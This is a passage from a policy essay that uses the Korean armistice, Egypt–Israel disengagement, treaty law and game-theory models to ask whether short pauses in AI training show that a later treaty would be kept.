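The commission's membership made this harder to fix. In October 1953 the UN Command asked for a mobile team to investigate intelligence that North Korea had secretly brought in fighter aircraft in containers. The Polish and Czechoslovak members delayed the visit, and when the team reached the airfield, it found no containers of aircraft. The Swiss member asked for the airfield's log to find out whether the fighters there had arrived before or after the armistice, but the base commander refused. The Czechoslovaks wanted to report that the aircraft had been there during the war, but the Swedes and the Swiss would not sign that, so the commission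 sent no report.

Sweden told a UN committee in 1954 that no control had taken place in the North for many months, and in 1955 it recommended abolishing the commission, according to *Arms Inspection In Korea*, an article in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past.

On 31 May 1956 the UN Command announced that it would suspend the inspectors' work in the South for as long as the other side "continues in default", according to a footnote to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Korea*. The northern side offered to accept a temporary withdrawal of the teams to the demilitarised zone if the commission could still send out mobile teams when necessary. The UN Command refused and planned to complete the withdrawal by 9 June.

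The weapons ban lasted another year. At a meeting of the joint commission on 21 June 1957, General Litzenberg of the UN Command listed alleged violations of 13(d). According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, he declared that his side would no longer consider itself bound by the paragraph until the military balance was restored and the other side showed it was willing to comply. His North Korean counterpart called this an attempt "to wreck the Armistice Agreement".

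The northern violations were probably real, but they were also convenient for the United States. A cable of May 1957, held by the National Security Archive, describes American plans to bring in modern equipment, including several weapons of "dual capability", which could carry nuclear or conventional warheads. The plans included the timing of the statement on 13(d). *The Journal of Soviet Ambassador to the DPRK A. M. Puzanov* (1957) records that ten days before the meeting, North Korea's foreign minister, Nam Il, told friendly ambassadors that the Americans were already delivering weapons and would soon try to make this legal. Once inspection had broken down, neither side could show that it was keeping the ban, and both had reasons to break it.

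### Why the line held

The line survived all this and the war did not resume, but compliance along the line was far from perfect. Both sides sent combat soldiers into the demilitarised zone wearing police armbands. From 1959 North Korea fortified its checkpoints there, and the UN Command responded with its own measures.

The difference most likely arose because the two rules needed different kinds of evidence. Soldiers facing an attack across the line would have known about it within minutes and could have shot back without waiting for a Swedish officer to confirm it. But inspectors could look inside a crate at a North Korean railway station only if North Korea let them in. A cap on training compute could well have the same weakness.

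It probably also helped that the UN Command kept the ceasefire and the demarcation line in force when it suspended the inspections in the South and then renounced the weapons ban. The Hague articles allow a party to denounce an agreement over a "serious" violation but don't define one, so Levie suggested in 1956 that negotiators specify which provisions were that important. If an AI agreement did this, one side could respond to a broken reporting rule by suspending its own reports, and everyone would still know that a forbidden training run would end the pause.

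Jonsson judges that the neutral commission still contributed significantly to peace after 1957, even though its inspectors had lost most of their job, and that both Koreas by then wanted it to stay. Its contribution is hard to verify because large armies and the American guarantee to the South were also discouraging an attack.

### Do stronger agreements last longer?

The political scientist Virginia Page Fortna tried to answer this in her book *Peace Time* (2004), which examines 48 ceasefires in wars between states since 1946, including armistices such as Korea's. She recorded what each agreement contained and whether and how soon the same states went back to war.

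Many of the ceasefires were still holding when the study ended, so she could not simply average how long they had lasted. She used hazard analysis instead, which estimates the risk that war resumes at a given moment if peace has lasted until then:

$$h(t) = \lim_{\Delta t \to 0} \frac{P(t \le T < t+\Delta t \mid T \ge t)}{\Delta t}$$

Here $T$ is the time at which war resumes. A ceasefire that is still holding after 20 years counts as 20 years without a resumption, even though nobody knows its eventual $T$. If agreements with buffer zones have a lower hazard than otherwise similar agreements without them, peace tends to last longer with a buffer zone.

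Fortna found that it did. Peace also tended to last longer when outside monitors or peacekeepers were present, when the parties had a joint commission to handle disputes, and when the terms were precise.

The apparent effect of strong agreements remained when Fortna controlled for things that make peace easier or harder, such as how decisively the war ended, how many people it killed and how often the two states had fought before. She needed these controls because two governments that are tired of war will readily agree to a buffer zone and would have kept the peace without one, so strong agreements might seem to work only because they were made in easy cases. She also compared successive ceasefires between the same enemies, such as India and Pakistan, where much of the background stays constant while the agreement changes.

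This is good evidence that the design of an agreement matters, but 48 cases are not many for separating the effects of individual features, and no control variable fully measures how much two governments want peace. Joint commissions and precise terms, at least, would be fairly easy to include in an AI agreement.

### When the settlement never comes

The Korean armistice was supposed to last until a political settlement, but more than seventy years later there isn't one. Levie already thought a settlement looked remote in 1956. Norton (1997), in *Ending the Korean Armistice Agreement*, was still discussing the legal issues involved in replacing the armistice.

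One explanation is that the armistice removed the reason to settle. Leaders make painful concessions to stop a war, and once the shooting has stopped they can wait for the other side to weaken instead. The long containment ceasefires in separatist conflicts seem to work this way. But more pressure probably would not have helped in Korea. The negotiators talked for two years while the war went on, and could agree only on an armistice. Another year of fighting would have killed many more people and probably left the political questions unresolved.

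Other conflicts have returned to war in the absence of a peace treaty. Egypt and Israel fought in 1956, 1967 and 1973 before they signed one in 1979. *From Treaties to Tweets* (2024) cites Armenia and Azerbaijan, whose long dispute led to several weeks of intense fighting in the autumn of 2020 and to war again in September 2023. Dinstein thinks another war is always a serious possibility while a peace treaty is delayed. Korea has avoided one so far, but has had to keep two large armies facing each other.

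A frozen AI pause might be quite a good outcome if the treaty's main purpose was to stop dangerous training, because the pause would already be doing that. But a fixed compute limit gets weaker with time. If the compute needed for a given performance falls threefold a year, then after four years, about as long as paragraph 13(d) lasted, a developer could stay under the limit and train a model that would have needed roughly 80 times the limit on the day of signing. Someone would have to keep lowering the limit while the talks on a settlement were stuck.

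The Korean agreement let its joint commission recommend amendments to keep the terms up to date. But the commission had five officers from each side and no chairman, so it could not recommend anything that either side opposed.

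## Peace treaties: ending a war in law

A peace treaty is an agreement between states that ends the legal state of war and sets the terms of peace. It usually fixes the border, returns prisoners, settles claims for damage and lets trade and diplomacy resume. It also ends rights that governments have only in wartime, such as the right to search ships, which Egypt claimed at Suez. A later attack does not legally resume the old war.

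A peace treaty also commits more people than an armistice. Generals can sign an armistice because it mostly concerns what their troops do. A peace treaty binds the whole state, including its courts, customs officers and future governments, and a parliament usually has to approve it. The Egyptian and Israeli chiefs of staff signed the agreement that separated their armies in January 1974, while Egypt's president and Israel's prime minister signed the peace treaty five years later.

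A peace treaty ends a war when it takes effect, and the war stays ended even if a party later renounces the treaty. A binding agreement on AI would be more like an arms-control treaty. The parties would have to keep within its limits every day, and training above those limits would become lawful again as soon as the agreement lapsed. Its rules on duration and withdrawal would therefore matter more than they do in a peace treaty.

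### Wars that ended without one

The Soviet Union declared war on Japan in August 1945 and did not sign the peace treaty that most of the other Allies made with Japan in 1951. When the two governments later negotiated, they could not agree on who owned the islands off Hokkaido that Soviet troops had occupied, so on 19 October 1956 they signed a joint declaration instead of a peace treaty. Under paragraph 1, in the text published by Japan's Cabinet Secretariat, the state of war would end on the day the declaration entered into force. The declaration also restored diplomatic relations and waived claims arising from the war. Paragraph 10, in the copy held by "The World and Japan" Database (1956), required both countries to ratify the declaration, so it bound them as a treaty would.

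The main thing missing was an agreement on the border. In paragraph 9, the two governments agreed to keep negotiating a peace treaty, and the Soviet Union agreed to hand over Shikotan and the Habomai islands after it was concluded. They never concluded one, as the Sasakawa Peace Foundation notes, and Russia still holds the islands. In 1960, after Japan signed a new security treaty with the United States, Moscow added the condition that foreign troops leave Japan before the handover.

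The United States ended its state of war with Germany in October 1951 without any agreement, through a resolution of Congress and a proclamation by President Truman. A treaty settling Germany's borders followed in 1990. Separate documents, decades apart, can evidently end the war, settle the claims and bind the state.

Negotiators on AI therefore don't need to insist on a document called a treaty. A ratified declaration could bind their countries to training limits and leave a harder subject, such as export controls on chips, for a later agreement, but that second agreement might never come. By 1956 Japan wanted its remaining prisoners back and a seat at the United Nations, and the declaration helped it get both. After that, two small island groups were probably too small a reward to make either government give way on the rest.

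### How binding a treaty is

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) contains the main rules on how treaties bind. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, "whatever its particular designation". The 1956 declaration fits that definition, but the accord between Trump and six AI companies doesn't, because companies aren't states.

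The convention entered into force in January 1980 and covers only treaties that states conclude after joining it. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it. Its central rules still matter for an American treaty because governments and courts mostly accept them as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the convention.

Governments often sign a treaty months or years before they ratify it. In the meantime, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a state that has signed from doing anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. This duty is narrower than a duty to comply with the treaty. A state that had signed a cap on training compute might be allowed a run slightly above the cap, but rushing to finish an enormous one before ratification would be hard to defend. A state can easily end the duty by making clear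 that it won't join the treaty. The United States did this in 2002, when it wrote to the UN that it did not intend to join the International Criminal Court, whose statute it had signed in 2000.

Article 25 lets states apply a treaty, or part of it, *provisionally* before it enters into force. The UN General Assembly resolution *Provisional application of treaties* calls this practice "essentially voluntary and optional", but states that choose it must follow the rules as if the treaty were already in force. A state can normally stop by telling the others that it doesn't intend to become a party. The resolution welcomed the *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021) by the International Law Commission, the UN's expert legal body, which includes a sample clause that lets either party end the arrangement by written notice.

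This puts provisional application between a trial and a full commitment. The parties would be trying the actual treaty, with its definitions, limits and inspectors, instead of trying one set of rules and then negotiating another, as in an ordinary trial pause. They could still leave easily. But they would need to agree on the text first, and a short pause is attractive largely because it postpones that. Provisional application can also last for decades. Governments applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

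Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party can leave a treaty that is in force in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 says a party may not withdraw on its own unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it. A state withdrawing on either ground must give at least 12 months' notice.

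A treaty can therefore be binding without being irrevocable. A treaty that any party may leave on a month's notice is fully binding, but never for more than a month ahead. A six-week ceasefire with a fixed term commits the parties for longer on the day it begins.

Article 60 deals with material breach, which means rejecting the treaty without a legal ground or violating a provision essential to its purpose. This standard is clearer than the "serious" violation in the Hague rules. If one party to a two-party treaty commits a material breach, the other may suspend or terminate the treaty. If a treaty has more than two parties, the others can do so by unanimous agreement, and a party that the breach especially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. But when a treaty works only if everyone complies, a material breach may entitle any other party to suspend its own obligations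 entirely. The drafters had disarmament in mind, but a cap on frontier training would probably qualify too, so one country's secret training run could lawfully allow all the others to suspend their obligations.

Under Article 65, a state that wants to use such a ground must normally notify the others and wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. A developer could finish a large training run in that time, so the parties to an AI agreement would probably want to define "special urgency" in advance.

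Article 62 allows a party to leave a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. Hungary relied on this rule, among others, to try to leave a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams on the Danube, arguing in part that environmental knowledge had advanced. In 1997 the International Court of Justice answered that such advances were not completely unforeseen and that the treaty had provisions for adjusting to them. A state that tried to leave an AI agreement because training methods had improved would probably fail too, since every negotiator knows to expect such improvements.

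### Egypt and Israel: the first two steps

Egypt and Israel went from war to a peace treaty in less than six years, with two interim agreements on the way. Theirs is probably the best case for making peace in stages, though it started badly. Egypt broke the terms of an earlier ceasefire, in 1970, by moving anti-aircraft missiles up to the Suez Canal, according to *Sensors in the Sinai* (Vannoni, 1998), a study from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories.

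On 6 October 1973 Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal and attacked the Israeli forces occupying the Sinai Peninsula. The UN Security Council called for a ceasefire on 22 October, but the fighting stopped only on the 25th, after Israeli troops had crossed the canal in the other direction and surrounded Egypt's Third Army. On 11 November officers from both sides signed a six-point agreement at kilometre 101 on the Cairo–Suez road. Under it, UN soldiers would check that supplies going to the trapped army were non-military.

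This first stage tested whether the two armies could stop shooting, and the result was poor. The Egyptian negotiator, Mohamed Abdel Ghani El-Gamasy, reported 452 incidents before the next agreement and later described a war of attrition meant to keep the Israelis from consolidating their position. But both governments badly needed progress in the talks. Egypt's army could lose its supplies at any moment, while Israel was keeping about 100,000 troops in place and its economy had fallen to 70% of capacity.

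Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, argued for a larger Israeli withdrawal that both sides would see as the start of a process. This led to the disengagement agreement of 18 January 1974, later known as Sinai I. Its text is attached to the UN's *Letter dated 18 January 1974 from the Secretary-General* (Waldheim, 1974). Israel would pull back to a line about 20 kilometres east of the canal, and a UN force would patrol a buffer zone between the armies. On its side of the zone, each army could keep only 7,000 troops and 30 tanks, and UN inspectors would check these limits.

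Kissinger reported in *Telegram From Secretary of State Kissinger to the Department of State* that El-Gamasy proposed a timetable of two 15-day redeployments, followed by ten days for checking positions and weapons. UN soldiers took over each strip of land from the Israelis, held it for a few hours and passed it to the Egyptians. The operation finished on 4 March without trouble.

Sinai I tested whether each side would move its troops on schedule and let outsiders count its tanks. Israel gave up less than a tenth of the Sinai, but this was the first land it had returned since capturing the peninsula in 1967, as the Israel State Archives' *The Agreement on Separation of Forces with Egypt, Sinai I* (2014) points out. Egypt accepted limits on its forces east of the canal. It also secretly agreed to prepare the canal for reopening and to restore civilian life in the cities along it, according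 to a newspaper report cited in *Keeping the Peace Between Egypt and Israel, 1973–1980* (1980). Israel had asked for this to reduce tension. With ships in the canal and people in the cities, Egypt would have a good deal to lose in another war.

### Early warning instead of mountain passes

The next step was harder. Egypt wanted to regain its oil fields, which supplied about half of Israel's oil, and the Giddi and Mitla passes, the main route across the Sinai for large mechanised forces. Israel wanted Egypt to renounce the state of war. President Anwar Sadat refused, because other Arab states would see that as abandoning them. Israel's prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin, had told a newspaper that Israel's goal was to separate Egypt from Syria and delay further negotiations until after the American election of 1976. The talks collapsed in March 1975.

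Israel's defence minister, Shimon Peres, said Israel needed twelve hours' warning of an attack but would get six under the proposed withdrawal. The solution was to use surveillance to make up for some of the lost land. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General* (1975) contains the agreement, known as Sinai II, which Egypt and Israel signed on 4 September. Israel withdrew from the passes and the oil fields. Each country got a surveillance station in the new buffer zone, with up to 250 staff. Up to 200 American civilians would watch the passes and report any armed movement to both governments and the UN.

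The wording on war was also a compromise. Egypt did not renounce the state of war, but both governments promised not to threaten or use force against each other. Sinai II was explicitly not a final peace agreement, but it would remain in force until a new agreement replaced it.

Nasser, Sadat's predecessor, had ordered an earlier UN force out of the Sinai in May 1967, and war followed within weeks. Sinai II made it harder for one side to remove the Americans, because Egypt and Israel had to ask together to dismiss them. The Americans could also leave if they were in danger or no longer necessary. The UN force stayed too, eventually on longer terms. *Keeping the Peace* lists two extensions of six months, two of three months, then three of a year each.

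This second agreement tested whether Israel could feel safe with less land and better warning. The American system began operating in February 1976, with seismic, acoustic, magnetic and infrared sensors across 620 square kilometres. The sensors went off about 200 times a day, mostly because of authorised vehicles, aircraft, camels and gazelles. Operators identified the cause of each alarm and could get a report of a violation to both governments within five minutes. Early on, Israeli rifle practice and Egyptian construction blasting each made the other side fear that the war had restarted, and the Americans quickly explained what was happening.

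By January 1980 the system had reported 90 violations, 67 of them Israeli and two Egyptian. But these figures cover only the area around the passes, where the sensors were much closer to Israeli positions than to Egyptian ones. Israel was accusing Egypt of breaking the agreement elsewhere. According to *Keeping the Peace*, *The Jerusalem Post* wrote in September 1977 that Egypt's illicit military activities in the Sinai were no military threat but endangered the whole idea of moving gradually towards peace. Two months later, Sadat flew to Jerusalem to address Israel's parliament. Egypt's compliance that autumn was therefore a very poor guide to its willingness to make peace.

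Israel could have recovered the passes and the oil fields only by going to war, and the oil fields were the first thing to change hands. In return, Egypt mostly made promises, including to let non-military cargoes bound to or from Israel pass through the canal. Egypt could take back these promises more easily than Israel could retake the territory, an imbalance the United States partly offset. On the day the two sides initialled Sinai II, it signed side agreements with Israel on aid, arms and future diplomacy, and also gave Egypt assurances, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel-United States Memorandum of Understanding* (1975).

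### The treaty and the withdrawal

In September 1978 President Jimmy Carter spent 13 days at Camp David with Sadat and Israel's new prime minister, Menachem Begin, and they agreed on a framework for peace. Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty on 26 March 1979. The treaty ended the state of war when they exchanged ratifications the following month, and it recognised the old border between Egypt and British-ruled Palestine.

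The treaty gave Israel three years to leave the rest of the Sinai. Israel first withdrew to a line across the middle of the peninsula, within nine months, and only after that exchanged ambassadors with Egypt. The binding treaty therefore still included a test, and each side received something important before the withdrawal was complete. But Israel now had a legal duty to finish withdrawing, whereas after Sinai I and Sinai II it had been free to stop where it was.

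The treaty also set permanent limits on forces. Egypt could keep 22,000 troops and 230 tanks in the western Sinai, but only civilian police along the border. Israel could keep 4,000 troops and no tanks in a strip on its own side of the border.

The monitoring nearly collapsed at the start, when Soviet opposition ended the UN force's mandate in July 1979. The American mission took over the inspections at Egypt's and Israel's request. It reported only 29 minor violations during the withdrawal, which Israel completed in April 1982. A new Multinational Force and Observers, independent of the UN, then replaced the American mission. *Steadfast Vision, Flexible Implementation*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, attributes the force's success to a fixed purpose, flexible methods and the continued support of both countries.

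Israel permanently gave up the whole Sinai peninsula, including its settlements and air bases there. Egypt agreed not to use war to settle the dispute, and the Arab League suspended it for a decade. But Egypt carried out only limited parts of the eleven agreements on normal relations that followed the treaty, according to the Washington Institute's *Israeli-Egyptian Peace*, and the two national broadcasters made only one joint programme. A Leiden University thesis by Basch (2026) finds that security cooperation has nevertheless continued through regional crises, whatever the two governments say in public.

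### What else explains the success

Vannoni writes that the confidence gained from monitoring contributed greatly to the peace. This may be somewhat generous, since the study comes from Sandia's centre for cooperative monitoring. Ensio Siilasvuo, the Finnish general who commanded the UN force until August 1975, thought the American system added very little security. *An Evaluation of the U.S. Early Warning System in the Sinai* (1977), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the system met its terms. But in a passage that Vannoni quotes, it also judged that the surveillance itself mattered less than the American presence. If that is right, the sensors worked partly because a powerful country was visibly committed to the agreement.

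The two governments also had strong reasons to settle. The 1973 war had shaken Israel's belief that its borders were safe and its army unbeatable. Sadat was falling out with the Soviet Union and could not easily fight again without its weapons, while American support offered a way to recover the Sinai peacefully. The Cairo Review's *The Peacemakers' War* describes the enormous effort the United States put into getting an agreement, especially after Sadat's visit to Jerusalem. The withdrawal was also unusually easy to divide into steps, because the Sinai was a large, mostly empty desert that Israel could return a strip at a time. Countries could perhaps place computing clusters under monitoring one by one, but they cannot hand back the knowledge of how to train a model.

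Making peace in stages probably helped. In January 1974 Israel would not have agreed to leave the whole Sinai, and Sadat could not have signed a separate peace. Each agreement reduced the immediate danger of war and gave the leaders time to change their minds, though Rabin had openly hoped to use some of that time to avoid going further.

Israel took a similar first step with Syria. In May 1974, after more shuttle diplomacy by Kissinger, the two countries signed a disengagement agreement with a UN-patrolled buffer zone on the Golan Heights. Their armies largely kept to it for decades, but fifty years later there was still no peace treaty.

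## Does a kept pause show that a treaty would be kept?

Syria's good record of compliance and Egypt's disputed one were both poor guides to which country would make peace with Israel. The case for trying short AI pauses before a treaty depends on compliance being a fairly good guide. It has five premises:

1. Rivals can agree on a revocable pause sooner than on a treaty.
2. A party that keeps the pause reveals something about its intentions.
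3. Running the pause shows whether the monitoring works.
4. A failed trial costs little.
5. All of this holds for AI training.

If all five are true, a trial lets governments find out whether a treaty would work without risking much. But rivals can agree quickly on a short pause largely because so little is at stake, which also means that a government planning to break a treaty has little reason to break the pause.

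### Small steps and costly steps

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined two parties who would each give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other did the same. Whoever pays second can keep the money instead, and since both can foresee this, they may never agree. If they split the gift into, say, a hundred payments of $10,000, either can stop as soon as the other does, so neither risks more than one payment. Schelling also suggested that rivals with a large issue to settle should first negotiate some minor ones for practice, so that each can show it understands what good faith will be worth later.

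Small steps can also help a party cheat. Schelling pointed out that someone facing a threat of massive retaliation can do the forbidden thing a little at a time, so that no single step triggers the retaliation. Under a training pause, a developer might try a two-day run, then a four-day run, and describe both as maintenance.

In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a Cold War strategy of small steps called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction (GRIT). One country would make a conciliatory move on its own, and would take greater risks only if the other reciprocated. Harvard's Belfer Center says that each move had to be small and reversible enough not to endanger American security, and that President Kennedy knew of Osgood's book when he began his own initiative towards Moscow in 1963.

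A reversible move may not convince anybody, though. In the model in Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), a conciliatory gesture should reassure a rival only if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. If a government that plans to cheat could make the same gesture just as easily, its rival learns nothing. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested the model in the laboratory and found strong support for the direction of its predicted effects, although people playing for small sums are in a very different position from governments deciding whether to stop a weapons programme.

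*Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, reaches a similar view from three American and Soviet cases. It advises a government that wants a response to choose measures that require a sacrifice and are hard to reverse, nearly the opposite of Osgood's rule. Bidgood and Revill acknowledge that three cases are not many, but the theory supports the same conclusion.

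Even a sincere government may not dare to make the sacrifices that would reveal its motives. *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* (Montgomery, 2006) argues that states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only when offensive and defensive weapons differ and neither kind has the advantage. Frontier AI probably doesn't meet that condition. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help repair or exploit them, so a country that stops training gives up some of its defence along with its offence.

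### Why a short pause should be quicker to agree

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models two states that would both gain from either of two agreements but disagree about which is better. Each holds out in the hope that the other will give in. Let $x$ be the first state's share of the benefit under the agreement it prefers and $y$ its share under the other one. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be what each state loses per year without an agreement, and $r$ the rate at which both discount the future. If neither gives in immediately, the expected delay is

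$$\tau = \frac{x-y}{r\,[\,1+c_1+c_2-(x-y)\,]}$$

For example, with shares of 0.6 and 0.4 and costs of 0.5 each, the expected delay is just under seven months at a discount rate of 20% a year and more than two years at 5%. States that care more about the future hold out longer because they expect to enjoy the better terms for longer. Fearon shows that, by the same logic, they settle faster when the benefits of an agreement will last only a short time.

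There is good support for the idea that a six-week pause is easier to agree on than a ten-year treaty, but this may not hold if everyone expects the pause's terms to carry over into the treaty. The parties would then be bargaining over ten years and may hold out longer for better terms. They could reduce this problem by stating that the trial's definitions and limits set no precedent, though negotiators would probably treat them as precedent anyway.

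Quick agreement can also be a bad sign. In Fearon's model, states that expect an agreement to be unenforceable have no reason to bargain seriously over it, and one may concede at any time without intending to comply.

Rivals may not need to negotiate much to pause. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, observed that the nuclear powers had by then stopped testing for some time without a formal agreement, each presumably because it expected the other to resume if it did. He thought such tacit limits had to be simple, and preferably all-or-nothing, since neither side could be sure of guessing where the other had drawn a more complicated line. A complete stop to pretraining fits that description better than a compute cap with exemptions.

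### What a clean record is worth

Suppose that country A wants to know whether its partner is sincere, meaning that the partner intends to keep the eventual treaty. Let $p$ be the probability A gives to this before the trial. A sincere partner always keeps the pause. An insincere partner keeps it anyway with probability $q$. If an insincere partner cheats, A catches it with probability $d$. An insincere partner can therefore finish the trial with a clean record by behaving or by cheating unnoticed. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives

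$$P(\text{sincere}\mid\text{clean}) = \frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,[\,q+(1-q)(1-d)\,]}$$

The part in square brackets equals $1-d(1-q)$. How much A learns therefore depends on $d(1-q)$, the chance that an insincere partner cheats and is caught. The following figures are illustrations, not estimates, and all assume A starts at $p=0.5$.

| Chance that an insincere partner behaves ($q$) | Chance that A catches cheating ($d$) | Probability of sincerity after a clean trial |
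|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.52 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.74 |

If nine out of ten insincere partners would keep the pause anyway, A learns almost nothing from seeing it kept, and much better inspectors hardly help. A trial that demands little has this weakness because an insincere partner has little reason to break it. For example, a developer that has just finished one training run and won't be ready for the next until spring can keep a winter pause whatever its intentions.

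Repeating an undemanding trial helps only slowly. Twenty clean trials of the kind in the top row would raise the probability to about 0.74, the same as one demanding trial with good inspectors. If each lasted six weeks, this would take more than two years. The figure also assumes that an insincere partner decides separately each time whether to cheat. A partner that has resolved to behave until the treaty comes will keep all twenty pauses, so A will learn nothing from them.

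The formula also leaves out false alarms, such as those that rifle practice and blasting caused in the Sinai. Suppose that false alarms spoil an otherwise clean record 5% of the time. After a reported violation in the easy trial in the top row, A should still think there is about a one-in-three chance that its partner is sincere. In the demanding trial in the bottom row, the chance would be about 7%. A government that ended the process over one reported violation of an easy pause would quite often punish a sincere partner.

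Muhammad Amir, in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, argues that an AI pause would require trust that doesn't exist. Amir would start with easier restraints that benefit each country whatever its rivals do, such as human control over lethal decisions, and expects mutual observance to build a thin track record for deeper cooperation. These may be good rules, but if every country would follow them out of self-interest, $q$ is 1, and following them is no evidence that a country would keep a promise that went against its interests.

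### Cheats who wait

The remedy seems to be a series of gradually more demanding pauses, an approach theorists have studied as "starting small." *Starting Small in Project Choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) models a manager who decides in each period how much to entrust to an employee, without knowing how tempted the employee is to betray that trust. The manager would like bad employees to reveal themselves while the stakes are low, but a bad employee who expects much higher stakes in the next period will behave now and wait.

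In their model, cooperating at stakes $\alpha$ earns the employee $\alpha$ per period, if each period has length one. Betrayal earns $\alpha x$ once and ends the relationship. An employee with a high enough $x$ will betray eventually. Such an employee prefers betraying now to betraying in the next period only if

$$\frac{\alpha_{\text{next}}}{\alpha_{\text{now}}} < \frac{x-1}{\delta x}$$

where $\delta$ is the weight the employee gives to a payoff one period later. With $\delta=0.9$, the right-hand side stays below 1.11 however large $x$ is. If the stakes are going to rise by more than about 11% in the next period, even the most tempted employee will wait.

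A ten-year treaty lasts about 87 times as long as a six-week pause. If the stakes rise roughly in proportion, a government that plans to cheat has a strong reason to keep the pause and save its cheating for the treaty. Intermediate pauses of three months, six months and a year would still double the stakes each time. This reasoning assumes that the government is sure the next stage will come. If it thinks a treaty is unlikely, it has more reason to cheat during the trial, so a pause may be a better test when nobody is very confident of what will follow.

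Starting small works under the right conditions. Hua and Watson prove that if the stakes rise gradually enough, cooperation is possible no matter how many employees are bad. They also cite laboratory evidence, including an experiment by Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson in which people who could choose the stakes of a two-round game started small to cooperate. But governments can't easily split an AI agreement into dozens of steps, each slightly larger than the last, and training methods would probably change a good deal before they finished.

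### How long cheating goes unnoticed

Whether A's partner complies depends on what kind of partner it is and also on what it gains by cheating before anyone notices. Game theorists study this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each period, each side either pauses or trains. If both pause, each gets $R$. If both train, each gets $P$, which is worse. A side that trains while the other pauses gets $T$, the highest payoff.

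Suppose that both sides pause until one discovers that the other is cheating, after which both train for good. Detection lag, the time between a violation and its discovery, is $k$ periods. A cheat therefore enjoys $T$ for $k$ periods and gets $P$ from then on. If each side weights a payoff one period later by $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1, then pausing is at least as good as cheating when

$$\frac{R}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; \frac{T(1-\delta^k)+P\,\delta^k}{1-\delta}, \qquad\text{which simplifies to}\qquad \delta^k \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

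Fearon derives an equivalent condition with time running continuously, and counts the time needed to respond as part of the lag.

If $T=5$, $R=3$ and $P=1$, the right-hand side is 0.5. Then $\delta$ has to be at least 0.5 if the other side notices after one period, and at least 0.89 if it takes six. With monthly periods, the six-period case requires valuing a payoff a year away at a quarter or more of the same payoff today, which most governments could manage.

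The condition becomes much harder to meet if the payoff from cheating is larger. If $T$ rises to 20 and the other payoffs and the six-month lag stay the same, $\delta$ has to be about 0.98, so a payoff a year away must be worth at least 80% of one today. A government that fears losing the race altogether within the year might not value the future that highly. An AI lead could well make $T$ this large, because the leader can use its best models to build the next ones.

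In a short trial, a party that cheats can gain only a few weeks' head start, so $T$ is probably low. A party might therefore keep the pause but break the treaty, even if its attitude to the future hasn't changed.

### Known end dates, and renewal

The condition above assumes that the pause has no known last day. If it has one, neither side can lose future cooperation by cheating on that day, so both may cheat. Since both expect this, neither has a reason to comply the day before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. Slow detection makes this worse. If inspectors need eight weeks to discover a forbidden training run, a party can cheat throughout a six-week pause without being caught until it is over. Only the fear of losing a later agreement could then deter cheating.

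The usual answer is to make the pause renewable. As long as neither side knows which term will be the last, the reasoning has no final day to start from. Suppose neither side discounts the future, but the pause may end in any month. The chance that it continues for another month then replaces $\delta$. With the original payoffs and a one-month lag, a 50% chance of continuing each month is enough. With a six-month lag, the monthly chance must be at least 89%, which amounts to a 50% chance that the pause will last another six months.

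Fearon gives little weight to the last-day problem because small changes remove it, such as leaving the parties unsure when the last day will be. That seems right for a pause that both sides expect to renew, but it doesn't quite cover notice periods, since everyone knows the last day once a party gives 60 days' notice that it is leaving. A long notice period gives the other side time to prepare, but also gives both sides more time to cheat without consequences.

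### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's first 25 years

The best-known treaty with something like a trial period is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Article X called for a conference 25 years after the treaty took effect in 1970 to decide whether it would continue indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, as the Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995* describes. In 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely.

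The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the main case in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001), which argues that when governments can't tell how the gains from an agreement will be divided, they can sign it for a limited time, see how it works out and renegotiate. This method is less valuable when many other things affect the results, because nobody can then tell what the agreement itself did. *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, Koremenos's later study of a random sample of international agreements, found that governments do use limited terms more when they are more uncertain. *Networked Nonproliferation* adds that, with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states also couldn't know whether partners they trusted at the time would stay trustworthy.

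Koremenos's theory supports a trial of the rules more strongly than a trial of each other's good faith, because the parties in it are finding out who gains from the agreement. A fixed-term AI pause could show, for example, that a limit on pretraining hurts one country's companies far more than another's, and the parties could correct this in the treaty.

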